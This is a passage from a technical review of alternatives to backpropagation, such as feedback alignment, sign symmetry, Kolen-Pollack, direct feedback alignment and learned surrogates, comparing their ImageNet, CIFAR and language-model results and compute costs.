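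One problem is that fixed backward weights make the error signal the wrong size. The forward weights change size during training but the backward weights don't, and the mismatch multiplies at every layer. If the backward weights are 20% too large in each layer, the signal is about six times too large after 10 layers and about 9,000 times too large after 50. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the mismatch by choosing the starting weights carefully, but the remaining mismatch still hurt performance.

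The inaccurate direction of the updates doesn't fully explain feedback alignment's poor results, because the harm also depends on whether the deviation from the true gradient is random or systematic. Moskovitz and colleagues trained the nine-layer network with backpropagation but added enough random noise to put the updates about 45 degrees from the true gradient, a gradient alignment of 0.71. ImageNet error rose only from 45.5% to 46.0%. Noise centred on the true gradient mostly cancels out over thousands of batches, whereas feedback alignment sends its errors through the same wrong matrix every time.

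Convolutional layers are especially difficult to train with feedback alignment. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) reports that earlier researchers blamed the shared filters, which leave a layer with less flexibility to both solve the task and match its feedback. But another control in the 2018 experiments counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a network with backpropagation while pulling its forward weights towards arbitrary random matrices, and the ImageNet error was 45.9%. Convolutional networks can therefore classify well with weights that align with random matrices, but feedback alignment doesn't find those weights.

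### Copying only the signs

Sign symmetry gives each backward weight the sign of its forward counterpart but not its magnitude. Liao, Leibo and Poggio had already tried it on smaller tasks. In the three-weight chain, both backward weights and both error signals would be 1. The gradient alignment over the two lower weights would be 0.87, compared with 0.12 for random backward weights.

In a wider network, correct signs on the weights don't guarantee correct signs on the error signals. Suppose a unit feeds two units above it through weights of 0.2 and 0.9, and their error signals are 1 and −0.5. The true signal for the lower unit is 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25, but sign symmetry gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

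Sign symmetry works surprisingly well despite this. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*, trained two standard networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, on ImageNet for 50 epochs. ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with skip connections that carry activations past each block of layers. Its top-1 error was 33.14% with backpropagation, 37.91% with sign symmetry and 90.52% with feedback alignment. AlexNet is an older design without skip connections, to which they added batch normalisation (rescaling each unit's activations using their mean and spread over the batch). Its error was 49.15% with backpropagation and 47.57% with sign symmetry. The 1.6-point lead may only reflect tuning, but the result shows that sign symmetry can work without skip connections.

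Sign symmetry did worse on ResNet-50. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) tested it for comparison and reported a best error of 32.6%, against 22.9% for backpropagation.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the brain could wire up matching signs during development, using chemical signals to guide the connections. That would be enough only if the signs then stayed fixed. When Moskovitz and colleagues froze the signs after five epochs of ImageNet training, the error rose from 51.2% to 66.1%. Without freezing, many weights were still changing sign after 300,000 batches. Sign symmetry therefore needs continual copying, although only of one bit per weight.

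### Learning the backward weights

Akrout and colleagues tested two ways for the backward weights to learn the forward ones without copying anything. A weight mirror does it with noise. While the network is not learning its task, a layer produces random activations $x$, which pass through the forward weights to give $y = Wx$. The backward weights then change by

$$\Delta B = \eta\, x y^{T} - \lambda B$$

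If the forward weight is 3, a random activation of 1 gives an output of 3, and −1 gives −3. The product of activation and output is 3 either way, so the backward weight moves towards a multiple of 3. In a full layer, the random activations are independent, so the contributions of other connections average out and $B$ approaches a multiple of $W^{T}$. The decay term $\lambda B$ erases the random starting values and keeps $B$ from growing without limit.

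The Kolen-Pollack rule, from 1994, needs no separate noisy phase. If two weights always receive the same update and shrink by the same fraction each step, the difference between them must shrink as well:

$$W(t) - B(t) = (1-\lambda)^{t}\,\big[W(0) - B(0)\big]$$

If a forward weight and its matching backward weight receive the same updates and both decay by 1% per step, the gap between them also shrinks by 1% per step. Weights of 3 and −1 start 4 apart and are about 0.03 apart after 500 steps, whatever the updates are. Kolen and Pollack's original scheme sent the weight changes from one path to the other, which is no more realistic in a brain than sending the weights. Akrout and colleagues noticed that this was unnecessary. The forward update is the product of the activation below and the error signal above, and the backward connection between the same two units can compute that product from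 the signals that reach it.

On ImageNet with ResNet-18, top-1 error was 30.2% for weight mirrors, 29.2% for Kolen-Pollack and 30.1% for backpropagation. With ResNet-50, the errors were 23.4%, 23.9% and 22.9%. These differences are around the size of the standard errors, which were 0.4 to 0.7 points. Feedback alignment had 97.4% error on ResNet-18 and 98.9% on ResNet-50. The weight mirror's error signals stayed within 25 degrees of those backpropagation would compute in every layer, and Kolen-Pollack brought the angle close to zero within 20 epochs. For feedback alignment, the angle remained above 80 degrees in most layers.

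Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) had trouble reproducing the weight-mirror result. In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, they rebuilt the procedure for ResNet-18 with the published settings and got 63.5% accuracy instead of about 70%. A search over 824 settings raised it only to 64.07%, and neither the published settings nor those found by the search could train other architectures at all. Some of the gap may be because Akrout and colleagues passed batch normalisation's scaling factors from the forward path to the backward path, while Kunin and colleagues, to keep the rule local, ruled out such transfers during mirroring in their search.

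The forward and backward weights had matched in direction but not in size. After five epochs, the backward weights were orders of magnitude larger than the forward ones in the first layer and orders of magnitude smaller in the last. Kunin and colleagues traced this to the rule itself. In a simplified layer with one weight in each direction, the weights hold steady only if the square of the layer's input equals the decay rate. Otherwise they grow exponentially or shrink to nothing.

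Their remedy, information alignment, also penalises the backward path for turning a layer's output into large signals. This makes the rule similar to training an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, much as target propagation trains its feedback. Weight decay makes the feedback weights approach the transpose of the forward weights instead. After a search over 628 settings, information alignment reached 67.93% accuracy with ResNet-18, against 70.06% for backpropagation. The same settings also worked on deeper ResNets, though the gap to backpropagation widened with depth. They chose the settings by accuracy on the same validation images used for the reported score, so 67.93% is probably slightly too high.

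Kunin and colleagues roughly matched backpropagation by dropping the requirement that the rule be local. Their rule, symmetric alignment, pulls each backward matrix a little towards the transposed forward matrix at every step. It reached 69.84% accuracy on ResNet-18, 76.29% on ResNet-50 (against 76.05% for backpropagation) and 79.15% on ResNet-152v2 (against 79.31%), without any tuning for the new networks. But the rule needs some way to measure the forward weights. Kunin and colleagues hope that neurons could estimate them from noisy activity, a method other researchers had demonstrated in small networks.

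### What the successful methods have in common

The ResNet-18 results on ImageNet line up fairly well with how closely the backward weights follow the forward ones:

| Method | Backward weights | Top-1 error | BP baseline | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Fixed and random | 97.4% | 30.1% | Akrout and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | Fixed and random | 90.5% | 33.1% | Xiao and colleagues |
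| Sign symmetry | Same signs | 37.9% | 33.1% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Weight mirror, rebuilt | Learned, often wrong in size | 35.9% | 29.9% | Kunin and colleagues |
| Information alignment | Learned, more stable | 32.1% | 29.9% | Kunin and colleagues |
| Weight mirror | Learned, nearly proportional | 30.2% | 30.1% | Akrout and colleagues |
| Symmetric alignment | Pulled towards the transpose | 30.2% | 29.9% | Kunin and colleagues |
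| Kolen-Pollack | Converge to the transpose | 29.2% | 30.1% | Akrout and colleagues |

This is good evidence that a network can learn ImageNet without an exact, instantaneous copy of its weights, but much weaker evidence that a different kind of learning scales. Once the backward weights match the forward ones, the network is computing the ordinary gradient. Al Mubasher and Awad see the same pattern across the whole field, where the largest-scale results still come from backpropagation and methods close to it.

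These methods are also less practical than backpropagation on a GPU. They all still run a full backward pass, store activations for it and have backward locking. They also need extra memory for a second set of weights, and the learned versions need extra computation to train it. Akrout and colleagues suggest that special-purpose chips would suit these methods better, because storing the forward and backward weights separately can save time and energy on such chips.

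### Rank collapse

Boeshertz and colleagues returned to plain feedback alignment in 2026 to find out why the weights stop aligning. They trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, tuning feedback alignment and backpropagation separately. As before, feedback alignment got worse with depth and only the upper layers aligned. They then measured the effective rank of the gradients, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a meaningful share of the update. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$,

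$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

During training, the gradients from backpropagation spread over nearly 100 effective directions, the most the measurement allowed. Under feedback alignment, the number stayed below 20 and ended at 12. Its successive updates pointed in similar directions, so the weights moved through only a small part of the space in which they might have aligned.

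To test whether low-rank updates caused the failure, Boeshertz and colleagues changed the rank directly. Muon, a recent optimiser, sets all the nonzero singular values of an update to 1, so that weak directions count as much as strong ones. In a network with four convolutional layers, Muon raised feedback alignment's accuracy from 59.5% to 69.5% and also improved the alignment. Restricting updates to their two or five strongest directions severely harmed feedback alignment but hardly affected backpropagation. Low rank apparently harms feedback alignment because the method must find its own backward path while it learns, which backpropagation doesn't have to do.

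Batch normalisation, which makes activations more varied, also helped. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on harder datasets:

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| With Muon | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| With batch normalisation | 37.1% | 21.6% |
| With both | 46.1% | 24.3% |
| Backpropagation with batch normalisation | 76.8% | 50.0% |

Accuracy is much higher than in the top row, but the top row is close to guessing. The ResNets that feedback alignment failed to train on ImageNet in 2018 and 2019 already used batch normalisation, so the gain from adding Muon to it is more informative. Muon adds 9 points on CIFAR-100 and fewer than 3 on Tiny ImageNet. Even with both, feedback alignment gets less than half of backpropagation's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Rank collapse seems to be part of the problem, but fixing it leaves most of the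 gap.

### How much error information does a layer need?

In *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, Hanut and Kadmon (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a very narrow error signal is enough. They factor each backward matrix as $B = QP$, where $P$ compresses the error signal from the layer above to $r$ numbers and $Q$ expands these to the width of the layer below.

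If both parts are fixed and random, training can fail even in a linear network. Suppose the network has two outputs and $P$ adds their errors. Errors of 1 and −1 then cancel, and the lower layer receives no signal although both outputs are wrong. Hanut and Kadmon therefore train both parts. They update $Q$ with a version of the Kolen-Pollack rule and train $P$ to capture the directions in which the errors vary most.

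With this training, they matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 in a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 512 units, with a rank of only $r = 10$, the number of classes. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with 50, 75 and 100 classes, the rank needed also equalled the number of classes. The method also worked on CIFAR-10 in a convolutional network and in a small vision transformer (an image classifier that uses the same attention mechanism as language models), where it sometimes did slightly better than backpropagation. Shrinking the layers to 64 units reduced accuracy significantly, so the network was still using its full width in the forward pass.

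These results are compatible with rank collapse. A ten-class task produces output errors in at most ten directions, so a narrow path can carry all of them if it learns which ones matter. Boeshertz and colleagues' finding that backpropagation tolerates low-rank updates is consistent with this. Fixed random feedback cannot learn which directions matter, and the successful method is again the one that trains its feedback.

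The narrow path could also save computation, since passing an error back through two thin matrices takes fewer operations than passing it through one large one. But the weight updates still take as much computation as before, and the saving depends on having few classes. A language model's vocabulary often has more tokens than a layer has units, so if the required rank grows with the vocabulary as it did with the number of classes in CIFAR-100, the error signal could not be compressed at all. A language model's errors may vary in far fewer directions than it has tokens, but experiments on images with at most 100 classes can't show whether they do.

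## Can the output error be sent directly to every layer of a convolutional network or transformer?

The feedback methods that matched backpropagation on ImageNet still pass the error down one layer at a time, so each layer has to wait for the layers above it. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the wait by sending the output error straight to every hidden layer through that layer's own fixed random matrix $B_l$. With $e$ for the output error and $J_l$ for the derivatives of the output with respect to layer $l$'s activations, as before, the error signals are

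$$\text{backpropagation: } \delta_l = J_l^{T} e, \qquad \text{direct feedback alignment: } \delta_l = B_l\, e,$$

and under both methods the weights of a hidden layer change by

$$\Delta W_l = -\eta\,\big(\sigma'(a_l) \odot \delta_l\big)\, h_{l-1}^{T}$$

In the three-weight chain, the output error is 1. With random feedback weights of 0.8 for the upper activation and −1 for the lower one, the error signals are 0.8 and −1, and neither depends on the other. The true signals are 0.5 and 1.5. In ordinary feedback alignment, each random weight replaces one forward weight. When the error is sent directly, the lower feedback weight replaces the product of the two weights above it, 3 × 0.5. In a deep network, the bottom layer's feedback matrix has to replace almost the whole network.

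Once the network has computed its output error, each layer can calculate its update using that error, its random matrix and the activations from the forward pass. With a separate processor for each layer, all the layers could update their weights at the same time. But the forward pass still has to go through the layers in order, and the backward pass takes only about two thirds of the computation in a training step, so even a backward pass that took no time would make a step only about three times faster. The layers also have to store their activations until the error arrives, so the method saves little memory.

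Nøkland's own tests were small. On MNIST, a network with seven hidden layers had 2.32% error with direct feedback alignment and 2.16% with backpropagation. In a network with 100 hidden layers, only direct feedback alignment learned (3.92% error), but Nøkland attributes backpropagation's failure to the very simple starting weights. To test whether the method could train a deep layer that the rest of the network depended on, he froze the first hidden layer at random values and trained the layers above with backpropagation until the training error was about 5%. He then trained the first layer with direct feedback. The error rose at first, then fell to zero.

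### Why convolutional layers are a problem

The matrix $B_l$ needs a row for every activation in the layer and a column for every output. For a fully connected layer with 1,000 units and 10 classes, that is 10,000 numbers. A convolutional layer has few weights but many activations. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 9,408 weights and produces 64 maps of 112×112 values, or 802,816 activations. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, its feedback matrix would hold 803 million numbers, more than 30 times the number of weights in the entire network, and take up 3.2 GB at the usual 32-bit precision. Bartunov and colleagues ran out of GPU memory for the same reason.

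Transformers mostly avoid this problem because they apply the same weights to every token, so one feedback matrix can serve all the tokens. For a layer of width 512 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that matrix contains about 16 million numbers.

Convolutions pose another difficulty besides memory. *Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2021) explains how a network learns from direct random feedback, and the explanation implies that convolutional layers can't learn from it in the same way. The paper starts with a small "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and derives equations that predict the student's error throughout training.

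The student learns in two phases. In the first, its upper weights align with the random feedback, as in ordinary feedback alignment. Upper weights that only copy a random vector are useless for the task, so in the second phase they lose some of this alignment as they fit the data.

The student can do both because many sets of weights compute the same function. With a sigmoidal nonlinearity, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so training can settle on the version that agrees best with the feedback. Flipping the signs of a ReLU unit's weights does change the output, so if the teacher has two units with positive outgoing weights, a ReLU student needs at least two units with positive feedback. If the feedback signs are random, a student with two units has a 25% chance of meeting this requirement, and a student with eight has a 96% chance.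 In the simulations, almost every ReLU student with four times as many units as its teacher learned perfectly.

Large networks have far more units than they need, which helps to explain why direct random feedback works in them at all. The feedback matrices largely determine which solution a network trained this way finds. Refinetti and colleagues trained four-layer networks from different starting weights but with the same feedback matrices. The final weights of any two had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 1, compared with at most 0.01 for networks trained with backpropagation.

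In a deep linear network that starts at zero, the weights take the form

$$W_l = B_l A_l B_{l-1}^{T},$$

where $A_l$ is a small square matrix built from the output errors seen so far. The updates follow the true gradient best when $A_l$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that $W_l$ is proportional to $B_l B_{l-1}^{T}$. This requires the errors on different outputs to be uncorrelated and similar in size. When Refinetti and colleagues made the outputs of a small regression task correlated or unequal in size, alignment got worse. This could be a handicap in language modelling, where some tokens are thousands of times more common than others, but they did not test it.

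A convolutional layer cannot satisfy the condition on $W_l$. A filter of three weights sliding over five pixels, written as a full matrix, has 25 entries, of which 12 are zero and the rest repeat the same three weights. The product of two random matrices has 25 unrelated entries, which no choice of three weights can reproduce. This is less of a problem for ordinary feedback alignment, because its backward step through a convolution can itself be a convolution with random filters.

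Refinetti and colleagues caution that direct feedback alignment might still find a good solution by a different route from backpropagation. Nøkland's convolutional network did fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, but its test error was 26.9%, compared with 22.5% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, the test errors were 59.0% and 51.7%.

### The first tests on modern architectures

In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020), Launay, Poli and colleagues argued that researchers had relied too much on image classification to judge the method. They applied it to eleven architectures in four other fields and compared most of them with both backpropagation and a shallow baseline.

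One task was to learn a 3D scene from photographs and render it from new angles, using a ten-layer fully connected network called NeRF. On synthetic scenes, NeRF reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) of 25.4 decibels with direct feedback alignment and 31.0 with backpropagation. The renders from direct feedback alignment were blurrier but had the right geometry, and they scored higher than an older system trained with backpropagation (22.3). In a cut-down version of the task, training only the top layer produced a diffuse cloud of colour.

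Direct feedback alignment came closer to matching backpropagation on recommender systems. On a dataset of nearly 46 million advertising records, the DeepFM model had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random clicked advert above a random unclicked one) of 0.7956 with direct feedback alignment and 0.7954 with backpropagation. But training only the top layer gave 0.7920, so credit assignment could add little, even if differences of 0.001 matter commercially. Deep & Cross, a model that depended more on its deep layers, scored 0.8009 with direct feedback alignment and 0.8104 with backpropagation, compared with 0.7324 for the shallow baseline.

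Graph networks, which classify items such as scientific papers from the links between them, also did well. On one citation dataset, a standard graph convolution reached 79.9% accuracy with direct error feedback, against 80.1% with backpropagation and 37.0% for the shallow baseline. But most of these networks have only two layers. The deepest, with five attention layers, trailed backpropagation by 7.3 points on the largest dataset.

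The language experiment is the most relevant to transformative AI. Launay and colleagues trained a transformer with six blocks and a width of 512 to predict the next token on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

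They tried two ways of delivering the error. The "macro" version sends it to the top of each transformer block and runs ordinary backpropagation inside the block. The "micro" version also sends it to the layers inside each block, but still uses backpropagation through the attention operation to reach the weights that feed it, and through the whole first block to reach the input embeddings.

| Training method | Perplexity with backpropagation's settings | Best perplexity |
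|---|---|---|
| Shallow baseline | 428 | not tuned |
| Direct feedback alignment, micro | 182 | 93.3 |
| Direct feedback alignment, macro | 95.0 | 52.0 |
| Backpropagation | 34.4 | 29.8 |

Measured by loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the macro version achieves about 79% of backpropagation's improvement over the shallow baseline, and the micro version about 57%. So the method does train deep layers in a transformer, but the micro version, which uses less backpropagation, does much worse. The macro version's loss is still 0.56 higher than backpropagation's, and the micro version's is 1.14 higher, which are large gaps for a language model.

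Tuning made an unusually large difference. The largest single improvement in the macro version, from 77.1 to 55.0, came from making the optimiser average squared gradients over about 1,000 steps instead of 50. Launay and colleagues concluded that intensive tuning could close the gap. A later study, covered below, compared the two methods at equal compute.

Direct feedback may also suit a language model better than an image classifier because a language model makes a prediction at every token. Each token has its own output error, which the feedback path can deliver to the same token in every layer. An image classifier makes only one prediction per image, so the same error has to train the activations at every position. Even in a language model, though, direct feedback leaves out how an activation at one token affects predictions at later tokens. Attention in the higher blocks carries information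 forward from that activation, and backpropagation gives it credit for helping with those predictions.

### Would untrained layers do as well?

Launay and colleagues were thorough by the standards of this field, where most researchers report only accuracy and gradient alignment. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) show in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* that a method can score respectably on both measures while its deep layers do nothing useful.

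They trained small residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In the control network, they froze the blocks at their random starting values and trained only the input layer, the normalisation and the final classifier.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Gradient alignment on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 | 32.1% |
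| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 | 13.3% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 | 8.8% |
| Frozen random blocks | 34.9% | – | 17.8% |

The network would have been more accurate if its blocks had been frozen instead of trained with direct feedback alignment, even though its accuracy of 29.7% is three times the chance level and an alignment of 0.19 looks like a weak but useful signal. The result was even worse in a small vision transformer, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25.6% with direct feedback alignment and 57.0% with frozen blocks.

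Hao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to runaway growth in the blocks' outputs. Each block learns to push its output along the error signal it receives, and a larger output always scores better on that local goal. Under backpropagation, the gradient shrinks when further growth stops helping, but a fixed random projection of the output error doesn't indicate when that happens. Nøkland noted in 2016 that hidden layers keep receiving updates as long as there is any output error, and recommended tanh because it caps the activations. Modern residual networks have no such cap, and in one of Hao and colleagues' networks the size of the residual stream grew from about 100 to about 100 million during training.

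This growth also invalidates the alignment measurement. Many transformers end with layer normalisation, which rescales the final activations to a standard size. If the activations are a million times larger, a small change in them has a millionth of the effect, so the true gradient shrinks by the same factor. In this network it fell to around $10^{-9}$. PyTorch, the software most researchers use, doesn't let the denominator of a cosine fall below $10^{-8}$, so the reported alignment no longer measures an angle.

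Averaging over layers hides a separate problem, which is that some blocks have almost no alignment. In a four-block network, feedback alignment had an overall alignment of 0.23, but 0.95 in the top block and 0.01 in the bottom block. Direct feedback alignment had an overall alignment of 0.10, with 0.39 in the bottom block and about zero in the top block.

Even a valid measurement of each layer's alignment doesn't predict whether the layers learn anything useful. Hao and colleagues added a penalty on large block outputs, which stopped the runaway growth, and compared direct feedback alignment with two probes. State Bridge learns to predict the network's final activations from those of the current layer, and Credit Bridge learns to predict a single score for the current activations. Each uses the gradient of its prediction. Credit Bridge had the highest alignment in the deep layers, 0.68, but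 its accuracy was only 36.0%, the same as that of direct feedback alignment, whose alignment was 0.15. State Bridge had an alignment of 0.32 and an accuracy of 45.3%.

They recommend three checks on any method of this kind. The activations should not grow more than 50-fold across a single block, the true gradient should be large enough for the cosine to be meaningful, and the trained network should beat the one with frozen blocks by at least two percentage points. The last check is the most important because only it can show that the deep layers help. It also conflicts with Launay and colleagues' claim that any alignment above zero is a sign of learning.

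Hao and colleagues may have judged direct feedback alignment too harshly, however. They gave every method the same learning rate and optimiser settings, and Launay and colleagues had found that settings chosen for backpropagation can nearly double the perplexity of direct feedback alignment. The networks were also small, and even backpropagation reached only 60.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both versions of Launay and colleagues' transformer did far better than the shallow baseline, so it easily passes the test of depth. The critique shows that a new method needs a comparison with untrained layers before anyone can tell whether it works, but it doesn't prove that direct feedback fails in general.

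### Learning the direct feedback

As with ordinary feedback alignment, the obvious fix is to train the feedback matrices. Roy and colleagues did this in 2025 with SVD-space alignment. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into input directions, output directions, and the amount by which the matrix stretches each input direction. In *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) say the method uses five local losses to move the feedback towards the directions of the forward weights. They say that learned feedback of this general kind sometimes matches backpropagation's accuracy, but they consider such methods complicated.

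Their own method, GrAPE, uses one loss. It measures how the output reacts to a small random push and adjusts the feedback to match:

1. During the forward pass, the algorithm adds a random perturbation $p$ to a layer's activations and computes the resulting change in the output, $J_l\,p$. It does this with forward-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives along with the forward pass.
2. It forms the estimate $\hat J_l = (J_l\,p)\,p^{T}$.
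3. It adjusts the feedback matrix to increase its cosine similarity with the estimate.
4. It updates all the layers in parallel, as in direct feedback alignment.

The estimate is correct on average. For the lower activation in the chain, the true derivative is 1.5 and the estimate is $1.5p^2$, which averages 1.5 if $p^2$ averages 1. A single estimate in a wide layer is very noisy, because one random direction reveals little about hundreds of others. Caillon and colleagues prove that its expected cosine with the true matrix is positive, with a lower bound of

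$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n_l}}\;\frac{\|J_l\|_2}{\|J_l\|_F},$$

where $n_l$ is the number of activations in the layer, and the fraction is the largest singular value of $J_l$ divided by the root of the sum of all their squares. The fraction is at most 1, so for a layer with 512 activations the guaranteed cosine is at most 0.035. For one with 200,000, as in the early layers of an ImageNet network, it is at most 0.002. The guarantee rules out feedback estimates that are wrong on average, but does not promise fast learning. To reduce the noise, GrAPE averages over the batch and perturbs either the activations or the weights, whichever are fewer.

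Once every few epochs, GrAPE also makes a calibration step, in which it updates all the weights with ordinary backpropagation on a single batch. An epoch has hundreds of batches, so these steps are well under 1% of the updates, and nearly all of training remains parallel. According to Caillon and colleagues, the calibration steps bring GrAPE much closer to backpropagation and improve plain direct feedback alignment too. It is surprising that so few exact steps matter so much. Because the best results depend on these steps, they require hardware that can run backpropagation, which rules out some physical devices.

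In a small convolutional network, GrAPE reached 73.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 69.3% for direct feedback alignment and 74.7% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 38.0%, 34.5% and 44.2%. Caillon and colleagues also report training transformers and deeper convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-56. On these models, GrAPE narrows the gap to backpropagation but does not close it. Backpropagation still runs inside the attention blocks, as it did in 2020. The argument for GrAPE relies heavily on gradient alignment, but Credit Bridge shows that alignment can be high even when deep layers contribute almost nothing.

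### Replacing the matrix with a small network

A learned matrix still gives every input the same feedback. In a nonlinear network, the true derivatives $J_l$ change from one input to the next, because each image switches different units on and off. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, therefore replace the matrix with a small network $G_l$, which they call a surrogate. It takes the activations of layer $l$ and tries to predict the correct answer, as the rest of the main network does:

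$$G_l(h_l) = M_{l,2}\,\sigma(M_{l,1} h_l), \qquad \delta_l = J_{G_l}^{T}\, e$$

$J_{G_l}$ contains the derivatives of the surrogate's output with respect to $h_l$, and $e$ is still the error of the main network. The surrogate has one hidden layer of 128 units and learns by gradient descent on the same labels. In a convolutional network, the surrogate first shrinks the activation maps by pooling, which avoids the enormous matrices of the original method.

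State Bridge also learns a model of the rest of the network and takes that model's gradient. In Hao and colleagues' tests, it was the only one of the four methods that clearly beat frozen blocks. Its margin was 10.4 points, compared with 18.3 for backpropagation under the same penalty. This is independent evidence that this kind of feedback can make deep layers useful.

Lin and colleagues report the largest image results for any form of direct feedback alignment discussed here. These are top-1 accuracies on full ImageNet:

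| Training method | ResNet-32 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 44.20% | 0.72% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 61.28% | 66.27% |
| Backpropagation | 69.22% | 73.58% |

The new method is 7 to 8 points behind backpropagation, on networks that are far better than the ones Bartunov and colleagues used in 2018. But these experiments used block-wise training, which split each network into only three modules. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, has 12 transformer blocks, so the exact gradient still passes through about four blocks within each module. The top module also receives the exact output error, so about a third of the network trains just as it would under backpropagation.

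This makes plain direct feedback alignment a poor control. On ViT-Tiny it scored 0.72%, far below what a trained top module could probably achieve on random features. On CIFAR-10, the same network reached 28.8% with plain direct feedback. That is close to the result in Hao and colleagues' small vision transformer, where frozen blocks did more than twice as well. An improvement from 0.72% to 66.27% could therefore come partly from no longer damaging the lower modules. Lin and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a network whose lower two modules stay frozen while backpropagation trains the top one, but they do provide some indirect evidence. In smaller networks on CIFAR-10, a simple classifier could identify the class from the middle and upper layers more accurately under their method than under other direct feedback methods.

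Lin and colleagues' results with more modules show how much their method relies on backpropagation. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 67.98% with backpropagation, 55.38% with the new method in four modules and 50.45% in 16. Even with 16 modules, the gradient passes through both convolutional layers of each residual block. At that division, the new method was less than two points better than an earlier one that learns ordinary feedback matrices from forward-mode derivatives (48.53%). ViT-Tiny's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell further as modules were added, from 91.15% with five to 77.88% with 13, compared with 92.26% for backpropagation. Lin and colleagues tested ImageNet only with three modules, but the results on smaller datasets suggest that accuracy would drop considerably with more.

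Nonlinearity also explains less of the gain than the method's name suggests. On CIFAR-100 with four modules, plain direct feedback reached 27.17% accuracy, learned surrogates with the same number of parameters but no nonlinearity reached 46.64%, and the full method reached 55.38%. About two thirds of the improvement came from learning the surrogates and from their extra layer.

Larger surrogates are more accurate but slower, and an accurate surrogate for the bottom of a deep network has to be nearly as complicated as the network above it. Lin and colleagues timed the slowest module's backward computation, assuming that all modules run in parallel. For ResNet-32, it took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 3.45 for a full backward pass. Using four-layer surrogates instead of two-layer ones raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 55.38% to 59.35%, but increased the time to 4.87 milliseconds, longer than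 backpropagation itself. In AlexNet, they gave the early layers deep surrogates and the later layers shallow ones. This came close to the accuracy of backpropagation, but the backward pass was only 1.1 times as fast.

Lin and colleagues also ran one language test, on WikiText-2. Perplexity was 84.0 with backpropagation, 88.0 with the new method and 229.6 with plain direct feedback. The new method's loss was only 0.05 higher than backpropagation's, a much smaller gap than Launay and colleagues found in 2020. But WikiText-2 has about two million words, and even the backpropagation model was much less accurate than the one Launay and colleagues trained on WikiText-103, which is fifty times larger.

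## Is a less accurate training method worth using if it is cheaper?

Direct feedback alignment skips part of the computation that backpropagation does, but it leaves a language model with a higher loss. *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) asks whether training 25% faster is worth a 5% drop in performance, or whether it would be better to use backpropagation with 25% less compute.

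A table of final accuracies can't answer this, because it gives only one point per method. A scaling law can. It is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as training compute grows. Researchers train models of several sizes and plot each one's loss against the compute spent so far. Small models learn quickly and level off, while large ones start slowly and end lower. The lower edge of all these curves is the compute-optimal frontier. For language models it is close to a power law,

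$$\mathcal{L}(C) \propto C^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is compute and the exponent $\alpha$ is negative. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $\alpha$.

A method can have a worse frontier than backpropagation in two ways. If its line is parallel to backpropagation's but higher, it needs the same multiple of compute at every scale. If its line is also flatter, the multiple grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a growing multiple for LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers in language modelling. They needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a moderate loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The choice between Adam and a simpler optimiser, by contrast, seemed to make the same proportional difference at every scale.

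### Direct feedback alignment at equal compute

For a transformer with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the forward pass takes about $2ND$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. Passing the error backward takes another $2ND$, and so does computing the weight updates, so training with backpropagation takes about $6ND$ in total. Direct feedback alignment replaces the backward error pass with one random projection that all the layers can share. The projection takes almost no compute, so the total falls to about $4ND$.

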